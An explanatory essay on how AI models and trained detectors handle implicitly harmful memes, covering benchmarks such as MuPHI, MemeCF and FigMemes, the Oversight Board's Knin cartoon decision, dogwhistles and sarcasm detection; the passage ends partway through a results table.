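
A program can fail on one of these memes because it can't combine the picture with the text, or because it doesn't recognise a reference, such as one to an old television show. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called MuPHI to isolate the first problem. It contains 1,630 images with text, 659 harmful and 971 harmless. The test is designed so that any harm arises only from the combination of image and text, and a reader needs no specialist knowledge to see it.

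The team began with 1,400 pairs of picture descriptions and captions from an earlier project on tricking image generators into producing harmful pictures. Each description and caption is harmless alone, but together they fall under hate speech, physical harm, pornography or fraud. The team generated the pictures with AI and put the captions on top. For the harmless versions, they used a language model to suggest positive phrases for the same pictures, and people chose among these. For example, a picture of a person eating with chopsticks has the caption "strange food tastes", which mocks East Asian food, while the harmless version has "lunch break". Two annotators reviewed every image and marked for revision any that were ambiguous or depended on a particular culture.

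Some of Saha and colleagues' labels are debatable. They count one image as harmful because it depicts counterfeiting. It shows hundred-dollar bills coming out of a machine, with the words "look like a million bucks". Many people would take it as a pun, and I doubt most moderators would remove it.

They tested GPT-5.5 and six open models, which anyone can download and run. The open models were small by current standards, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the plain version of the test, each model received the image and its text and had to decide whether the combination was harmful. In the "describe first" version, it had to describe the picture and explain the text separately before deciding. The table gives macro-F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for GPT-5.5 and three of the open models. Guessing would score about 50.

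| Model | MuPHI, plain | MuPHI, describe first | Hateful Memes, plain | Hateful Memes, describe first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | 67.3 | 71.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.6 | 75.6 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 45.9 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 52.4 |

GPT-5.5 was clearly the best, but its MuPHI score comes from only 96 images. It correctly judged 35 of the 48 harmful images and 43 of the 48 harmless ones. Its score on another sample of this size could easily be several points higher or lower.

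The open models mostly made the opposite mistake. They caught at least 87.5 percent of the harmful images but also flagged between 52 and 85 percent of the harmless ones. The wording of the task may have encouraged this, since the models were told they were experts in detecting implicit harm and asked to explain "the exact cross-modal harm mechanism", which suggests that there is one.

The open models scored an average of 17.5 points higher on MuPHI when they were asked to describe the parts first. So they could do much of the task without further training, although the method was unreliable on Hateful Memes. When GPT-5.5 described the parts first, it corrected two mistakes on MuPHI but made five new ones, each time calling a harmful image harmless. In one of the five, it correctly identified the sexual meaning but applied a narrower standard of harm. At least some of its errors are therefore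 disagreements about what counts as harmful, which better interpretation would not fix.

### Where the open models went wrong

Saha and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 mini to compare the open models' explanations of 330 images with written explanations that two annotators had reviewed and corrected. At least 87.5 percent of the models' explanations described the picture well, and the same was true for the text. But only 52 to 76 percent correctly named the mechanism of harm, depending on the model and the prompt.

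In the example of the machine and the hundred-dollar bills, one model described the banknotes correctly and explained that "look like a million bucks" is an idiom for looking impressive. It then treated these as two separate facts and concluded that the image was harmless.

The models missed the harm in this example, but they also tend to flag too much. Half of the test images were harmless, and the correct "mechanism" for those was that there was no harm, so a model would lose marks for inventing an insult as well as for missing one. The grader was also a language model, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

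De Giorgis and colleagues found examples of both mistakes when they tested eight open models on 609 multiple-choice questions about 307 memes from the Hateful Memes collection. One meme described a separate area of a camp as being "just for them". Two older Qwen models interpreted this as a sign of inclusion and missed the suggestion of segregation. Another meme put an offensive text on an unrelated picture of a small marsupial. The Qwen models interpreted the text correctly when asked about it alone. But when asked whether the meme was toxic, they treated the picture as relevant, as Grice's reader would, and made a false connection between the text and the animal's friendly appearance.

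The overall scores in that study are less informative. The three Qwen models correctly answered about 95 percent of the questions about topics such as the scene and background knowledge, and 80 to 87 percent of those about toxicity. But a Qwen model had also written the questions and answers. The test used only the 307 memes, out of an original 1,000, for which human judges approved both the toxicity question and its answer. This probably removed many memes that Qwen models misunderstand.

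*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure in Qwen2-7B, which gave a perfect literal description of a meme about a family trip in Mexico but missed its cruel point. The models in that study were small and old, the best being GPT-4o mini, so the results are weak evidence of what leading models can do now.

### Flip rates

Another way to test whether a model combines picture and text is to change one of them and see whether its answer changes. Saha and colleagues did this by pairing each harmful meme with a harmless near-copy. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model gives two different answers. The correct flip rate is the share for which it gets both right.

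Suppose a model judges 100 such pairs. It gets both memes right in 30 pairs and both wrong in 5. In the other 65 it gives both memes the same answer, so it is right about one of the two. Its flip rate is 35 percent and its correct flip rate is 30 percent. It has judged 125 of the 200 memes correctly, an accuracy of 62.5 percent, even though the decisive change made no difference to its answer in most of the pairs.

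The actual results were about as poor. The highest correct flip rate for any model and prompt was 35 percent on 457 pairs from MuPHI, in which only the text changed, and 25 percent on 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes, in which only the picture changed. One Hateful Memes pair has the caption "the latest and greatest. a truck that comes with a dishwasher!", which is a harmless joke with a picture of the appliance and a sexist one with a picture of a woman.

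Saha and colleagues don't say whether these figures include GPT-5.5, but its other results suggest that it would do much better on MuPHI. It correctly judged 35 of 48 harmful images and 43 of 48 harmless ones. If each harmful image were paired with a harmless one, in any combination, it would have judged both correctly in at least 30 of the 48 pairs, or 62.5 percent.

### Detectors that fail on unfamiliar memes

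Trained detectors often do very well on new memes from the collection they learned from. Saha and colleagues trained each detector on one of four collections and then tested it on all four: MuPHI, Hateful Memes, Harm-C (memes about COVID-19) and Harm-P (memes about US politics). ProCap and RGCL were designed for hateful memes, while the Qwen2.5-VL detector is a general vision-language model with extra training. The table shows some of the macro-F1 scores.

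| Detector | Trained on | Same collection | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCap | Harm-C | 80.8 | 46.2 |
| RGCL | MuPHI | 90.2 | 37.7 |
| RGCL | Harm-P | 89.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MuPHI | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Harm-C | 76.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful Memes | 62.1 | 64.2 |

Saha and colleagues think that the specialised detectors learned patterns peculiar to their training data. If the same politicians often appear in harmful memes, for example, a detector can learn to associate their names or faces with harm. This would be a serious problem for a platform, where the subjects of memes change every week.

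But the four collections also define harm differently. Training a detector to flag jokes about counterfeiting does not teach it which memes about COVID-19 are harmful, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with shortcuts. A fairer test would keep the definition the same. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, came closer to this by training detectors to recognise hate in memes about LGBTQ+ issues and then testing them on Hateful Memes. Their own detector's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 61.1 percent, and three others did worse on the new memes. Hateful Memes is difficult even for detectors trained on it, which explains some of the fall, but 61 percent is still a poor result.

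Saha and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a training method called CHIL, which rewards a model for its reasoning as well as its answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A second, small language model then grades the explanation, which can add up to 0.4 points for a correct answer but only 0.1 for a wrong one. The grader checks whether the explanation connects a specific detail of the image with specific words, relies only on the evidence it has described and leads to the answer. It doesn't receive the image, so it can't check whether the description is true.

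For models trained on MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, CHIL raised the score in all 27 tests on unfamiliar collections, but the average gain of 2.5 points was small next to the losses in the table. For models trained on Hateful Memes, CHIL lowered the score in seven of nine such tests. Saha and colleagues suggest this may be because the labels in that collection are inconsistent, and training a model to justify bad labels could make it worse.

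CHIL also raised correct flip rates, by at most 5.4 percentage points. The InternVL3 model reached 59.7 percent on MuPHI, up from 59.3 percent with ordinary training, but only 29.3 percent on Hateful Memes.

### How one word or object can reverse a label

Sharma and Patil's paper, from September 2026, also introduces MemeCF, a collection of 9,895 memes in which a small detail decides the label. They took the memes from six older collections and divided them into three tasks: recognising harm, hate and sarcasm. GPT-5.5 labelled each meme, picked out the decisive detail and proposed the smallest change that should reverse the label. Three other models checked its work, and people then reviewed what was left. Here are some of the changes it proposed:

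| Meme | Proposed change | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boys holding game controllers, with the words "shoot them" | Controllers become real guns | A remark about a game becomes a call for violence |
| A Pride Month greeting offering "free shots for everyone", with somebody pouring drinks | The drinks become a handgun | An invitation becomes a threat to LGBTQ+ people |
| "Congratulations, you've completed Netflix" | "Netflix" becomes "Jews" | A joke about watching too much television becomes a joke about killing people |
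| "Bake my damned cake", with a gun in rainbow colours | The rainbow becomes grey | An attack on gay people becomes a general complaint |
| Donald Trump with blank white eyes, promising not to harm the richest people in the country | His eyes become normal | A dehumanising attack becomes a political joke |

The first two changes show how a picture can determine which sense of a word is meant, as with "blast". "Shoot" and "shots" each have a harmless sense and a violent one, and a program that reads only the text cannot tell which one applies.

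The label on the last meme is much less convincing. Cartoonists often draw politicians as monsters, and most people would call this ordinary caricature whether the target was Trump or one of his opponents. The changes are also only proposals. To find out whether they reverse the meaning, researchers would have to make the altered memes and show them to people who had not seen the originals.

The decisive detail was in the text for 76 percent of the memes, in the picture for 19 percent and in both for 5 percent. Even when the detail is in the text, a program may still need the picture to understand it. Changing only the words makes "Love the way you smell today" harmless, but you need to see the skunk to know why it was an insult. A text-only model that Sharma and Patil trained reached 63.1 percent accuracy on the memes about hate.

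Their own detector, MemePIVOT, reached 71.4 percent on the same memes. It matches words with small patches of the picture, ignores those that have no match, and combines the result with a representation of the whole meme. Because GPT-5.5 proposed the labels, these figures partly measure how closely a detector's output matches GPT-5.5's.

### Results from frontier models

Sharma and Patil also compared MemePIVOT with four leading models of spring 2026. They used 354 test memes about COVID-19 from HarMeme, the collection that Saha and colleagues call Harm-C. The four models had not been trained on these memes, while MemePIVOT had been trained on other memes from the collection.

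| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| MemePIVOT | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8 |

Sharma and Patil conclude that trained detectors still outperform general models. This is true on HarMeme, but the comparison gave MemePIVOT an advantage. The general models received a one-sentence definition under which a meme was harmful if it had "the potential to cause harm", and they had to answer with a single digit. Almost any joke about a pandemic could meet that definition. MemePIVOT was trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it could learn how the annotators applied the definition. A fairer test would give the general models a more detailed rule or some examples.

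On unfamiliar memes, GPT-5.5 may instead outperform MemePIVOT. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7 macro-F1 on Hateful Memes in Saha and colleagues' test, while MemePIVOT, trained on LGBTQ+ memes, reached 61.1 percent accuracy. These are different measures from different studies, and GPT-5.5 may have been trained on some of the Hateful Memes, which have been public since 2020. GPT-5.5 did best on MuPHI, where the images were new and readers needed no outside knowledge. This suggests combining a picture with a caption is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since these tests.

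## How drawings, templates and coded symbols obscure the subject

Many political memes, unlike the images in MuPHI, require outside knowledge because they don't show the people they are about. The lifeboat drawing shows only an overcrowded boat with a town's name on it, not the refugees or councillors. This is visual abstraction, which means replacing a particular person, group or event with a drawing, stock character, symbol or template. Viewers have to work out the subject, and a program that searches for slurs, names or familiar faces may find none.

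### Three forms of visual abstraction

| Form | Example | What a viewer must know | What a program may fail to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised stock character | "Karen" | The type of person, and the faults people associate with it | A real face or a full name |
| Template | Distracted Boyfriend | What the format usually means | Anything in the picture that relates to the subject |
| Metaphor or symbol | Rats that stand for an ethnic group | Which group the symbol stands for, often from local history | A person from the group, or a word for it |

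A stock character reduces a type of person to a few features. "Karen" is a middle-aged white woman who makes unreasonable complaints, and a cartoonist can suggest her with little more than a haircut. In *Just a meme?*, Özkula and Prieto-Blanco (2025) examined memes about Karen and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. They argue that such memes can express contempt for women while seeming harmless when taken literally, because much of the meaning comes from the community that shares them. But someone may use the same drawing to mock a rude customer without feeling contempt for women in general.

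Much of a template meme's meaning comes from its format. One popular drawing shows a sweating man who can't decide which of two buttons to press, and people label the buttons with conflicting ideas. A viewer who has never seen the format may notice only the two statements. Facebook once argued that the character in a meme about the Armenian genocide could be either condemning or embracing its two statements, according to The Post Millennial's *Facebook oversight board overrules decision on user's Armenian genocide meme*.

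A metaphor or symbol need not resemble its subject. A rat or a lifeboat does not by itself indicate a particular nationality, so viewers rely on a place name, a recent event or an old insult to work out who is meant.

Drawings also cause trouble because they don't look like photographs. Liu, Geigle and colleagues (2022), in *FigMemes*, trained classifiers to recognise types of misogyny in photographic memes and tested them on other styles. F1 fell by up to 20 points, and drawings were especially hard. On their own collection of political memes, transfer from drawings to other styles was harder than the reverse. Any change of style therefore seems to cause problems, and memes change style constantly. Researchers have also studied hateful images hidden in AI-generated scenes, which people may notice even when moderation software does not.

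### Why a picture can't make a definite claim

With words such as "not", "because", "if" and "some people think", a writer can claim that newcomers will ruin a town, deny it, or report that the neighbours believe it. Pictures have no standard equivalent. The communication scholar Paul Messaris discusses this in *What's Visual about "Visual Rhetoric"?*, starting from Sol Worth's article "Pictures Can't Say Ain't". Worth argues that a false picture can't indicate that it is false.

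In July 2008 *The New Yorker* put a drawing of Barack and Michelle Obama on its cover. He wore Muslim dress, she looked like a 1960s radical, and an American flag burned in the fireplace. The magazine meant to ridicule rumours about the couple, but nothing in the drawing showed that it depicted other people's views. The title, "The Politics of Fear", appeared only on the contents page.

Messaris suggests that this lack of grammar can help a persuader. A 2008 video attacking Obama showed him alongside Paris Hilton and Britney Spears. In words, it described him as an even bigger star who was not ready to lead. Messaris thinks the pictures probably also suggested that he shared the two women's less flattering qualities, a claim the makers would have had to defend if they had put it in words. LibreTexts' *Syntactic Indeterminacy*, a textbook page that draws on Messaris's work, adds that viewers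 must make the connection themselves, and that people may find an idea more convincing if they helped to construct it.

There are good reasons not to draw too sharp a line between pictures and words. Words can be vague too, as *Toward a Theory of Visual Argument* points out, and courts spend much of their time deciding what a sentence meant. Messaris himself notes that many readers have taken offence at the racist speech in *Huckleberry Finn*, which Mark Twain meant as satire. Pictures can also come close to making an accusation. A Vietnam veteran's website combined the famous photograph of children fleeing napalm with the American flag and the face of Cardinal Spellman, who had supported the war. Messaris reads the image as the cardinal turning his back on the children.

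Still, a writer who notices an ambiguity can remove it by adding "not", whereas a cartoonist usually has to add words. The lifeboat drawing includes the words "Plenty of room!", but it remains ambiguous because the reader can't take them literally either.

### The Knin cartoon

In early December 2021, a Facebook page that described itself as a Croatian news portal posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon *The Pied Piper*. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled on the post in *Knin cartoon* (2022). In the video, a narrator explains that rats in the city of Knin wanted a "pure rat country" and began persecuting the people living there. A piper then lures the rats into a tractor, they disappear forever, and everyone lives happily ever after.

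The video never mentions Serbs. The Oversight Board identified them from clues like these:

| Detail in the video | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| The city gate says "Knin" instead of "Hamelin" | Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state in Croatia during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, which displaced many Serb civilians. |
| The piper comes from Čavoglave | The village is the birthplace of the singer of Thompson, a Croatian band known for an anti-Serb song. |
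| The rats sing "their favourite song" | The lyrics commemorate Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian Orthodox priest who led Serbian fighters in the Second World War. |
| The rats leave in a tractor | Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people now use tractors to humiliate and threaten Serbs. |

A program that described every frame of the video correctly would list rats, a piper, a gate and a tractor. The text and narration name two places but no ethnic group. Someone who knows the history would recognise that the video compares Serbs to vermin and celebrates their expulsion.

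The post had more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. Meta left it up. According to the decision's summary, about 40 moderators found no violation, but the full text quotes Meta as counting about 40 reviewer decisions, most on appeal, so there may have been fewer moderators. After several such decisions, software began rejecting new reports automatically. No reviewer passed the case to Meta's specialist teams.

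Meta's policy staff changed their minds twice after the board took up the case. In January 2022 they decided that the video violated the intent of the hate speech rule but not its wording, and removed it. Later, while writing their explanation for the board, they concluded that it violated the wording too and that every earlier review had been wrong.

All the reviewers spoke Croatian, so a language barrier can't explain the result. The board thinks they read the rule as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. That is plausible, since Meta tells reviewers to apply the letter of the rules without judging intent, and its policy staff at first made the same assumption. But the decision doesn't include the reviewers' own explanations. Some may have missed a reference, and others may have thought the video was satire, because the website it came from had already come up in a parliamentary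 debate about satire and free speech.

In June 2022 the board ruled that the video broke the hate speech rule by comparing an ethnic group to rats and supporting the group's expulsion. It also ruled that the video broke the rule on violence, because its reference to past violence was a veiled threat. Meta disputed the second finding because it wanted a clearer connection between the rats and the forced displacement, but the board thought the tractor made that connection clear enough.

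It also recommended that Meta state in its rules that implicit references count when people would reasonably understand them. In this case, users' comments were strong evidence that they had understood. Some wrote comments such as "Hate is a disease", and one asked the page to think of the harm to Croats living in Serbia. For most memes, reviewers have much less evidence. The lifeboat meme has no narrator or song, and its only specific clue is the name on the hull.

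### Tests of figurative meaning

A program has to recognise that the rats in the Knin cartoon are symbols before it can identify the cartoon's target. Liu and colleagues built FigMemes to test this step. They collected 5,141 memes posted between 2017 and 2021 on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, without using keywords to select topics. The board is known for far-right and hateful material, so the collection does not represent political humour in general.

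Three of the researchers labelled each meme with any of six types of figurative language, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The table shows the number of memes of each type and the F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the best text-only and picture-only programs.

| Type | Meaning | Memes | Text only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allusion | A reference to history, art or popular culture | 864 | 34 | 52 |
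| Exaggeration | Overstatement, including distorted features | 982 | 30 | 44 |
| Irony or sarcasm | Words that mean the opposite, or bitter mockery | 1,041 | 45 | 50 |
| Anthropomorphism or zoomorphism | Human traits for things or animals, or animal traits for people | 461 | 15 | 41 |
| Metaphor or simile | Giving one thing the properties of another | 1,050 | 36 | 45 |
| Contrast | A comparison, usually side by side | 499 | 46 | 56 |

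The picture mattered most for human and animal traits, where the text-only program nearly always failed. The best program using both text and picture averaged 46.7 across the six types, slightly below the picture-only program's 48.0.

Liu and colleagues examined 60 of the combined program's errors. Nearly 60 percent occurred because the program missed an outside reference, such as the yellow badge that the Nazis forced Jews to wear, or failed to connect text and picture in context. Of the ten errors they examined for the contrast category, nine probably came from a shortcut. Most training examples of contrast had two panels side by side, so the program had learned to look for two panels.

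The labels are uncertain. The three researchers' agreement was only 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, and other raters might agree even less, since these three had chosen the categories themselves. Even a correct label would not be enough for a moderator. "Metaphor" is the right label for the Knin cartoon, but it doesn't identify the Serbs as its subject.

Models from that period were generally weak at this. *MemeCap* (Hwang and Shwartz, 2023) also found that models struggled with visual metaphors and did much worse than people. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, March 2026) tested eight newer open models from the Aya, Gemma and Qwen families on part of FigMemes, as well as 1,500 memes from Memotion 2, which has sarcasm labels, and 2,108 from MET-Meme, which has metaphor labels. Each model had to label each meme and explain the label.

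The models labelled almost every meme as figurative. Human annotators had marked 495 FigMemes items as having no figurative meaning, but the largest model in each family left very few of these unlabelled and gave most of them one to three labels. Gemma 27B found 87.5 percent of the labels that people had assigned, but only 24.4 percent of the labels it gave were correct.

On the other two collections, the eight models did little or no better than a program that always answers "yes". Half of the MET-Meme items were metaphorical, so such a program would have an F1 of 66.7, and the models scored between 66.7 and 70.9. On Memotion 2, the program would score 63.4 and the models scored between 62.6 and 63.5, so they showed almost no ability to tell a sarcastic meme from a sincere one.

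Two people rated the models' explanations of 90 memes. In one meme, water spills away before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. All eight models correctly labelled it a metaphor, but their explanations missed the spill and so got the meaning wrong. Another meme put the words "Planning like a boss" on Success Kid, a template of a determined-looking baby that people use to celebrate small victories. Qwen 72B labelled it sarcastic, but its explanation described the meme as having no sarcasm. Gemma 12B also labelled it sarcastic, citing the contrast between the baby's expression and how chaotic planning often is.

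Some of the disagreements were not model errors. For two memes that people had labelled "not sarcastic", the raters found a model's case for sarcasm convincing. The prompts may also have encouraged the models to find figurative language, because they named a type and asked whether it was present. None of the eight models was among the leading models of 2026, and GPT-5.5 erred in the other direction on MuPHI, missing harm more often than it raised false alarms. Still, a moderator who uses a smaller model should not treat a fluent explanation as evidence that the model has understood the meme.

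### Dogwhistles

A dogwhistle is a word or symbol that carries a second meaning for insiders and looks ordinary to everyone else. Neo-Nazis use "88" for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), the philosopher Jennifer Saul describes how Austrian Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday. A policeman received a prison sentence for doing so.

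Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, calls a coded message an overt dogwhistle when its intended audience consciously recognises it. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard a pleasant phrase, while fundamentalist Christians recognised a reference to the power of Christ. Even insiders can disagree about what a code means, though. When Saul presented this example in the United States, some Christians thought her interpretation was exactly right and others thought it would make the sentence heretical.

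Saul also uses the word more widely, to include covert dogwhistles, which need no insiders and influence people who don't notice them. Her main example is a 1988 advertisement for George H. W. Bush about Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who committed further violent crimes while on leave from prison. It criticised the prison policy of Massachusetts, where Bush's opponent Michael Dukakis was governor. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was black.

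The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that voters who resented black Americans became more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of the advertisement. That link weakened after the civil rights campaigner Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. In Mendelberg's experiments, racial resentment was related to people's policy preferences after they saw an advertisement with an implicit racial appeal, but not after they saw one with an explicit appeal. Saul grants that the shift in the polls proves little on its own. After Donald Trump's rise, she became less sure that voters would reject a racist message they recognised.

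If Mendelberg is right, a covert dogwhistle poses an unusual problem for a detector because there may be no code to break. The photograph showed the man the advertisement was about, and the racial appeal came from the choice of this case and this picture. Her results also suggest that pointing out such an appeal can weaken it, even if the post stays up.

Klieber (2024) notes in *Silent Dogwhistles* that philosophers have mostly studied spoken and written dogwhistles. A case from the British left shows how differently people see the same picture. In 2012 the Labour politician Jeremy Corbyn commented online in support of an artist whose mural was about to be removed. The mural showed hook-nosed bankers, a classic antisemitic image. When the comment became a scandal in 2018, Saul at first thought Corbyn must have noticed the imagery. She was no longer certain after she found that many of her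 British friends had not recognised it and doubted her when she pointed it out.

Blocking a known code also blocks innocent uses of it. "88" may be the year somebody graduated. Anti-vaccination groups have used carrot, cake and pizza emojis to stand for vaccines, but most people who post a carrot emoji are not referring to vaccines. Saul also gives the example of the financier George Soros, whose name has become an antisemitic dogwhistle but whom people also have ordinary reasons to discuss. The innocent uses let authors deny that they intended the coded meaning, which Fus Holmedal (2026) argues helps dogwhistles to spread.

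### How symbols gain and lose extremist meanings

A list of coded symbols also goes out of date, because symbols change meaning. This happened long before the internet, as an example that Messaris takes from the historian Lester Olson shows. In 1754 Benjamin Franklin published a drawing of a snake cut into pieces, each labelled as a colony or region, with the words "JOIN, or DIE". At the time, during a war against France, it could pass for a pro-British message. About a decade later, opponents of Britain's Stamp Act reprinted it with the opposite meaning.

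The meaning of Pepe the Frog has changed more than once. The artist Matt Furie created him for a comic in 2005, and people used him for years in jokes about everyday life. During the 2016 US election campaign, far-right users adopted him, and the Anti-Defamation League added him to its list of hate symbols while noting that most uses were not bigoted. In 2019, pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong put him on their posters, and many did not know about his reputation in the United States.

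In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) developed a way to trace such changes. They gathered 160 million images from posts made between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Their software reduced each image to a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little after slight edits. It then grouped images with similar fingerprints and compared a typical image from each group with pictures on Know Your Meme, a website that documents memes. A difference of up to 8 bits counted as a match.

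One of the memes was Smug Frog, a version of Pepe. Some variants put the frog in a scene from *Jurassic Park*, and others showed it wearing a Nazi officer's cap in front of the gates of Auschwitz. Zannettou and colleagues print the fingerprints of three frogs from the Nazi group. Two differ by 6 bits, and the third differs from each of them by 12. The grouping method can still put all three together because it connects images through chains of close neighbours.

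Appearance alone would not show that the film joke and the Nazi frog belong to the same meme. Zannettou and colleagues therefore measured the distance between two groups in a way that includes human knowledge:

distance = 1 − (0.4 × appearance + 0.4 × meme + 0.1 × people + 0.1 × culture)

Each term in the brackets is a similarity between 0 and 1, and the last three come from the Know Your Meme entries. Two groups that share only the name of the meme have a distance of 0.6, which falls to 0.2 if they also look the same. Three of the researchers checked 200 groups and judged 89 percent of the matches with Know Your Meme correct.

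The study found that racist memes were extremely common in the fringe communities. /pol/ had a large influence on other sites because it produced so many memes, while The_Donald, a Reddit forum for Trump supporters, spread its memes more efficiently. But a fingerprint records only what an image looks like, so the two lifeboat posts would have identical fingerprints despite their opposite messages. This also limits image matching as a moderation tool.

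In 2023 Yiting Qu, Xinlei He and colleagues studied how people make new hateful memes by merging two images, or by adding an idea from a text to an existing image. They used a model that can compare pictures with both words and other pictures. They applied it to the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature, and found about 3,300 variants on 4chan, some of them linked to particular countries, people or organisations. The Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST(GZ), 2024) says the purpose is to flag new variants for human moderators to check.

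*Evolver* (2024) gives a vision-language model this kind of history. For each new meme, the system retrieves several similar older ones, prompts the model to summarise what they have in common, such as a hateful element, and then includes that summary when prompting it to judge the new meme. This should help with new versions of the Happy Merchant, which was hostile from the start. It is riskier for Pepe, because a Hong Kong protester's frog may look very similar to one from /pol/.

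## Irony and sarcasm: when the words are not meant

A viewer who recognises a symbol may still not know whether the person who posted it means it. Someone may post Pepe in a Nazi officer's cap because he admires Nazis or because he is mocking people who do. With irony, the audience has to notice that the author doesn't mean the words and then work out what he thinks instead. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target. Even for a seemingly easy case like the lifeboat caption, "Plenty of room!", there are three well-known accounts of what the author is doing.

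### Three accounts of irony

Grice treated irony as a kind of implicature, in which a speaker says something obviously false to convey the opposite. For example, if someone says "Plenty of room!" about an overloaded boat, listeners can infer that they mean "There is no room". *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (2022) describes this as the early definition of irony.

Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the use-mention distinction*, argued that an ironic speaker echoes somebody else's words or thoughts to show what he thinks of them. The poster's caption repeats what a councillor said, or might have said, in order to ridicule it.

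Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, replied that an ironic speaker pretends to be a foolish person talking to an uninformed audience. The poster pretends to be a foolish official calling people aboard, in front of an imaginary crowd that believes him. He expects the real members of the discussion group to recognize the pretense.

The accounts come apart when we apply them to both of the people who might post the drawing:

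| Account | A poster who fears newcomers | A poster who mocks that fear |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | Means "There is no room" | Means "There is no room", which he does not believe |
| Echo | Repeats the council's reassurance to ridicule it | Repeats the neighbours' alarm to ridicule it |
| Pretence | Plays a foolish official | Plays a panicking neighbour |

All three accounts give much the same reading of the poster who fears newcomers. But for the poster who mocks that fear, reversing the caption gives the view he is making fun of. A defender of Grice could answer that this poster is being ironic about the whole cartoon, including its sarcastic caption, so a second reversal restores "There is room". That answer works only for a reader who already knows how many times to reverse the caption.

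Some ironic remarks have no useful opposite. Suppose a passenger in a lifeboat asks "Shall we book again for next year?" A question is neither true nor false, so it has no opposite for the listener to infer. Or suppose a driver swerves in front of you without signalling and you say "I do love people who signal". You mean this literally, but the remark is still sarcastic. Sperber and Wilson argue that an ironic remark only sometimes implies the opposite of its literal meaning.

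Reversing the literal meaning also leaves out the speaker's attitude. Popa-Wyatt (2014) criticises Gricean accounts for this, since people use irony to mock, scorn or tease. A moderator who translates the caption as "There is no room" misses the contempt for people who say there is, and a rule against harassment would cover that contempt.

Unlike the traditional theory, the echo theory predicts that readers need something for the remark to echo. In *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) used a reading test to examine this difference and concluded that the traditional theory was inadequate. If a councillor had told the local paper that the town had "plenty of room", people who read the interview would presumably catch the irony in the lifeboat post sooner, but a program that receives only the image file would not have the interview to compare it with.

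*Irony and relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1998) replies to other linguists who doubted that all irony is an echo, or that a sharp line separates ironic remarks from sincere ones. The echo theory risks becoming impossible to refute if any opinion that somebody might hold counts as something to echo. For moderation, it hardly matters whether echo or pretence is the better theory, because under both a reader has to know whose view the author is mocking. Software that only flips positive words to negative ones doesn't check whose view that is.

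### The cues that a still image lacks

In conversation, speakers usually give listeners some help:

- an exaggerated or unusually flat tone
- slow speech, or heavy stress on one word ("*plenty* of room")
- a laugh, a sigh or a long pause
- a raised eyebrow, rolled eyes, a wink or a deliberately blank face

A meme has no tone of voice, and any face it shows usually belongs to a template such as Success Kid, not to the person posting it. People have therefore invented substitutes, such as "/s" at the end of a sentence, a winking emoji, alternating capitals or the hashtag #sarcasm. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* cites a linguist who says that words such as "definitely", "really" and "indeed" can also mark an echo. These markers are optional, and many people leave them out because labelling a joke makes it less funny.

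### How MMSD2.0 exposed a shortcut

MMSD, a collection of about 24,600 Twitter posts with pictures, appeared in 2019 and became a standard test for sarcasm detection. A post counted as sarcastic if the person who posted it had added a hashtag such as #sarcasm, and as not sarcastic otherwise. The great advantage of this method is that the label comes from the person who wrote the post.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MMSD2.0*, found that programs could use shortcuts to detect sarcasm in the original MMSD dataset. The sarcastic posts contained more than one hashtag on average, and the others fewer than one, so a program could often tell them apart by counting hashtags. Emoji were another clue, because 80.7 percent of the different emoji appeared in only one of the two groups. The "not sarcastic" labels were also unreliable, since people are often sarcastic without announcing it.

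Qin and colleagues deleted the hashtags and emoji and hired people to recheck every post labelled "not sarcastic". Judging by the totals before and after, the recheck changed about 1,090 of roughly 14,100 such labels, or 8 percent, to "sarcastic". A new annotator then relabelled 1,000 posts and agreed well with the revised labels (kappa 0.811). The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for programs trained and tested on each version of the dataset.

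| Program | What it uses | MMSD | MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Text only | 92.5 | 76.2 |
| ViT | Picture only | 63.4 | 69.7 |
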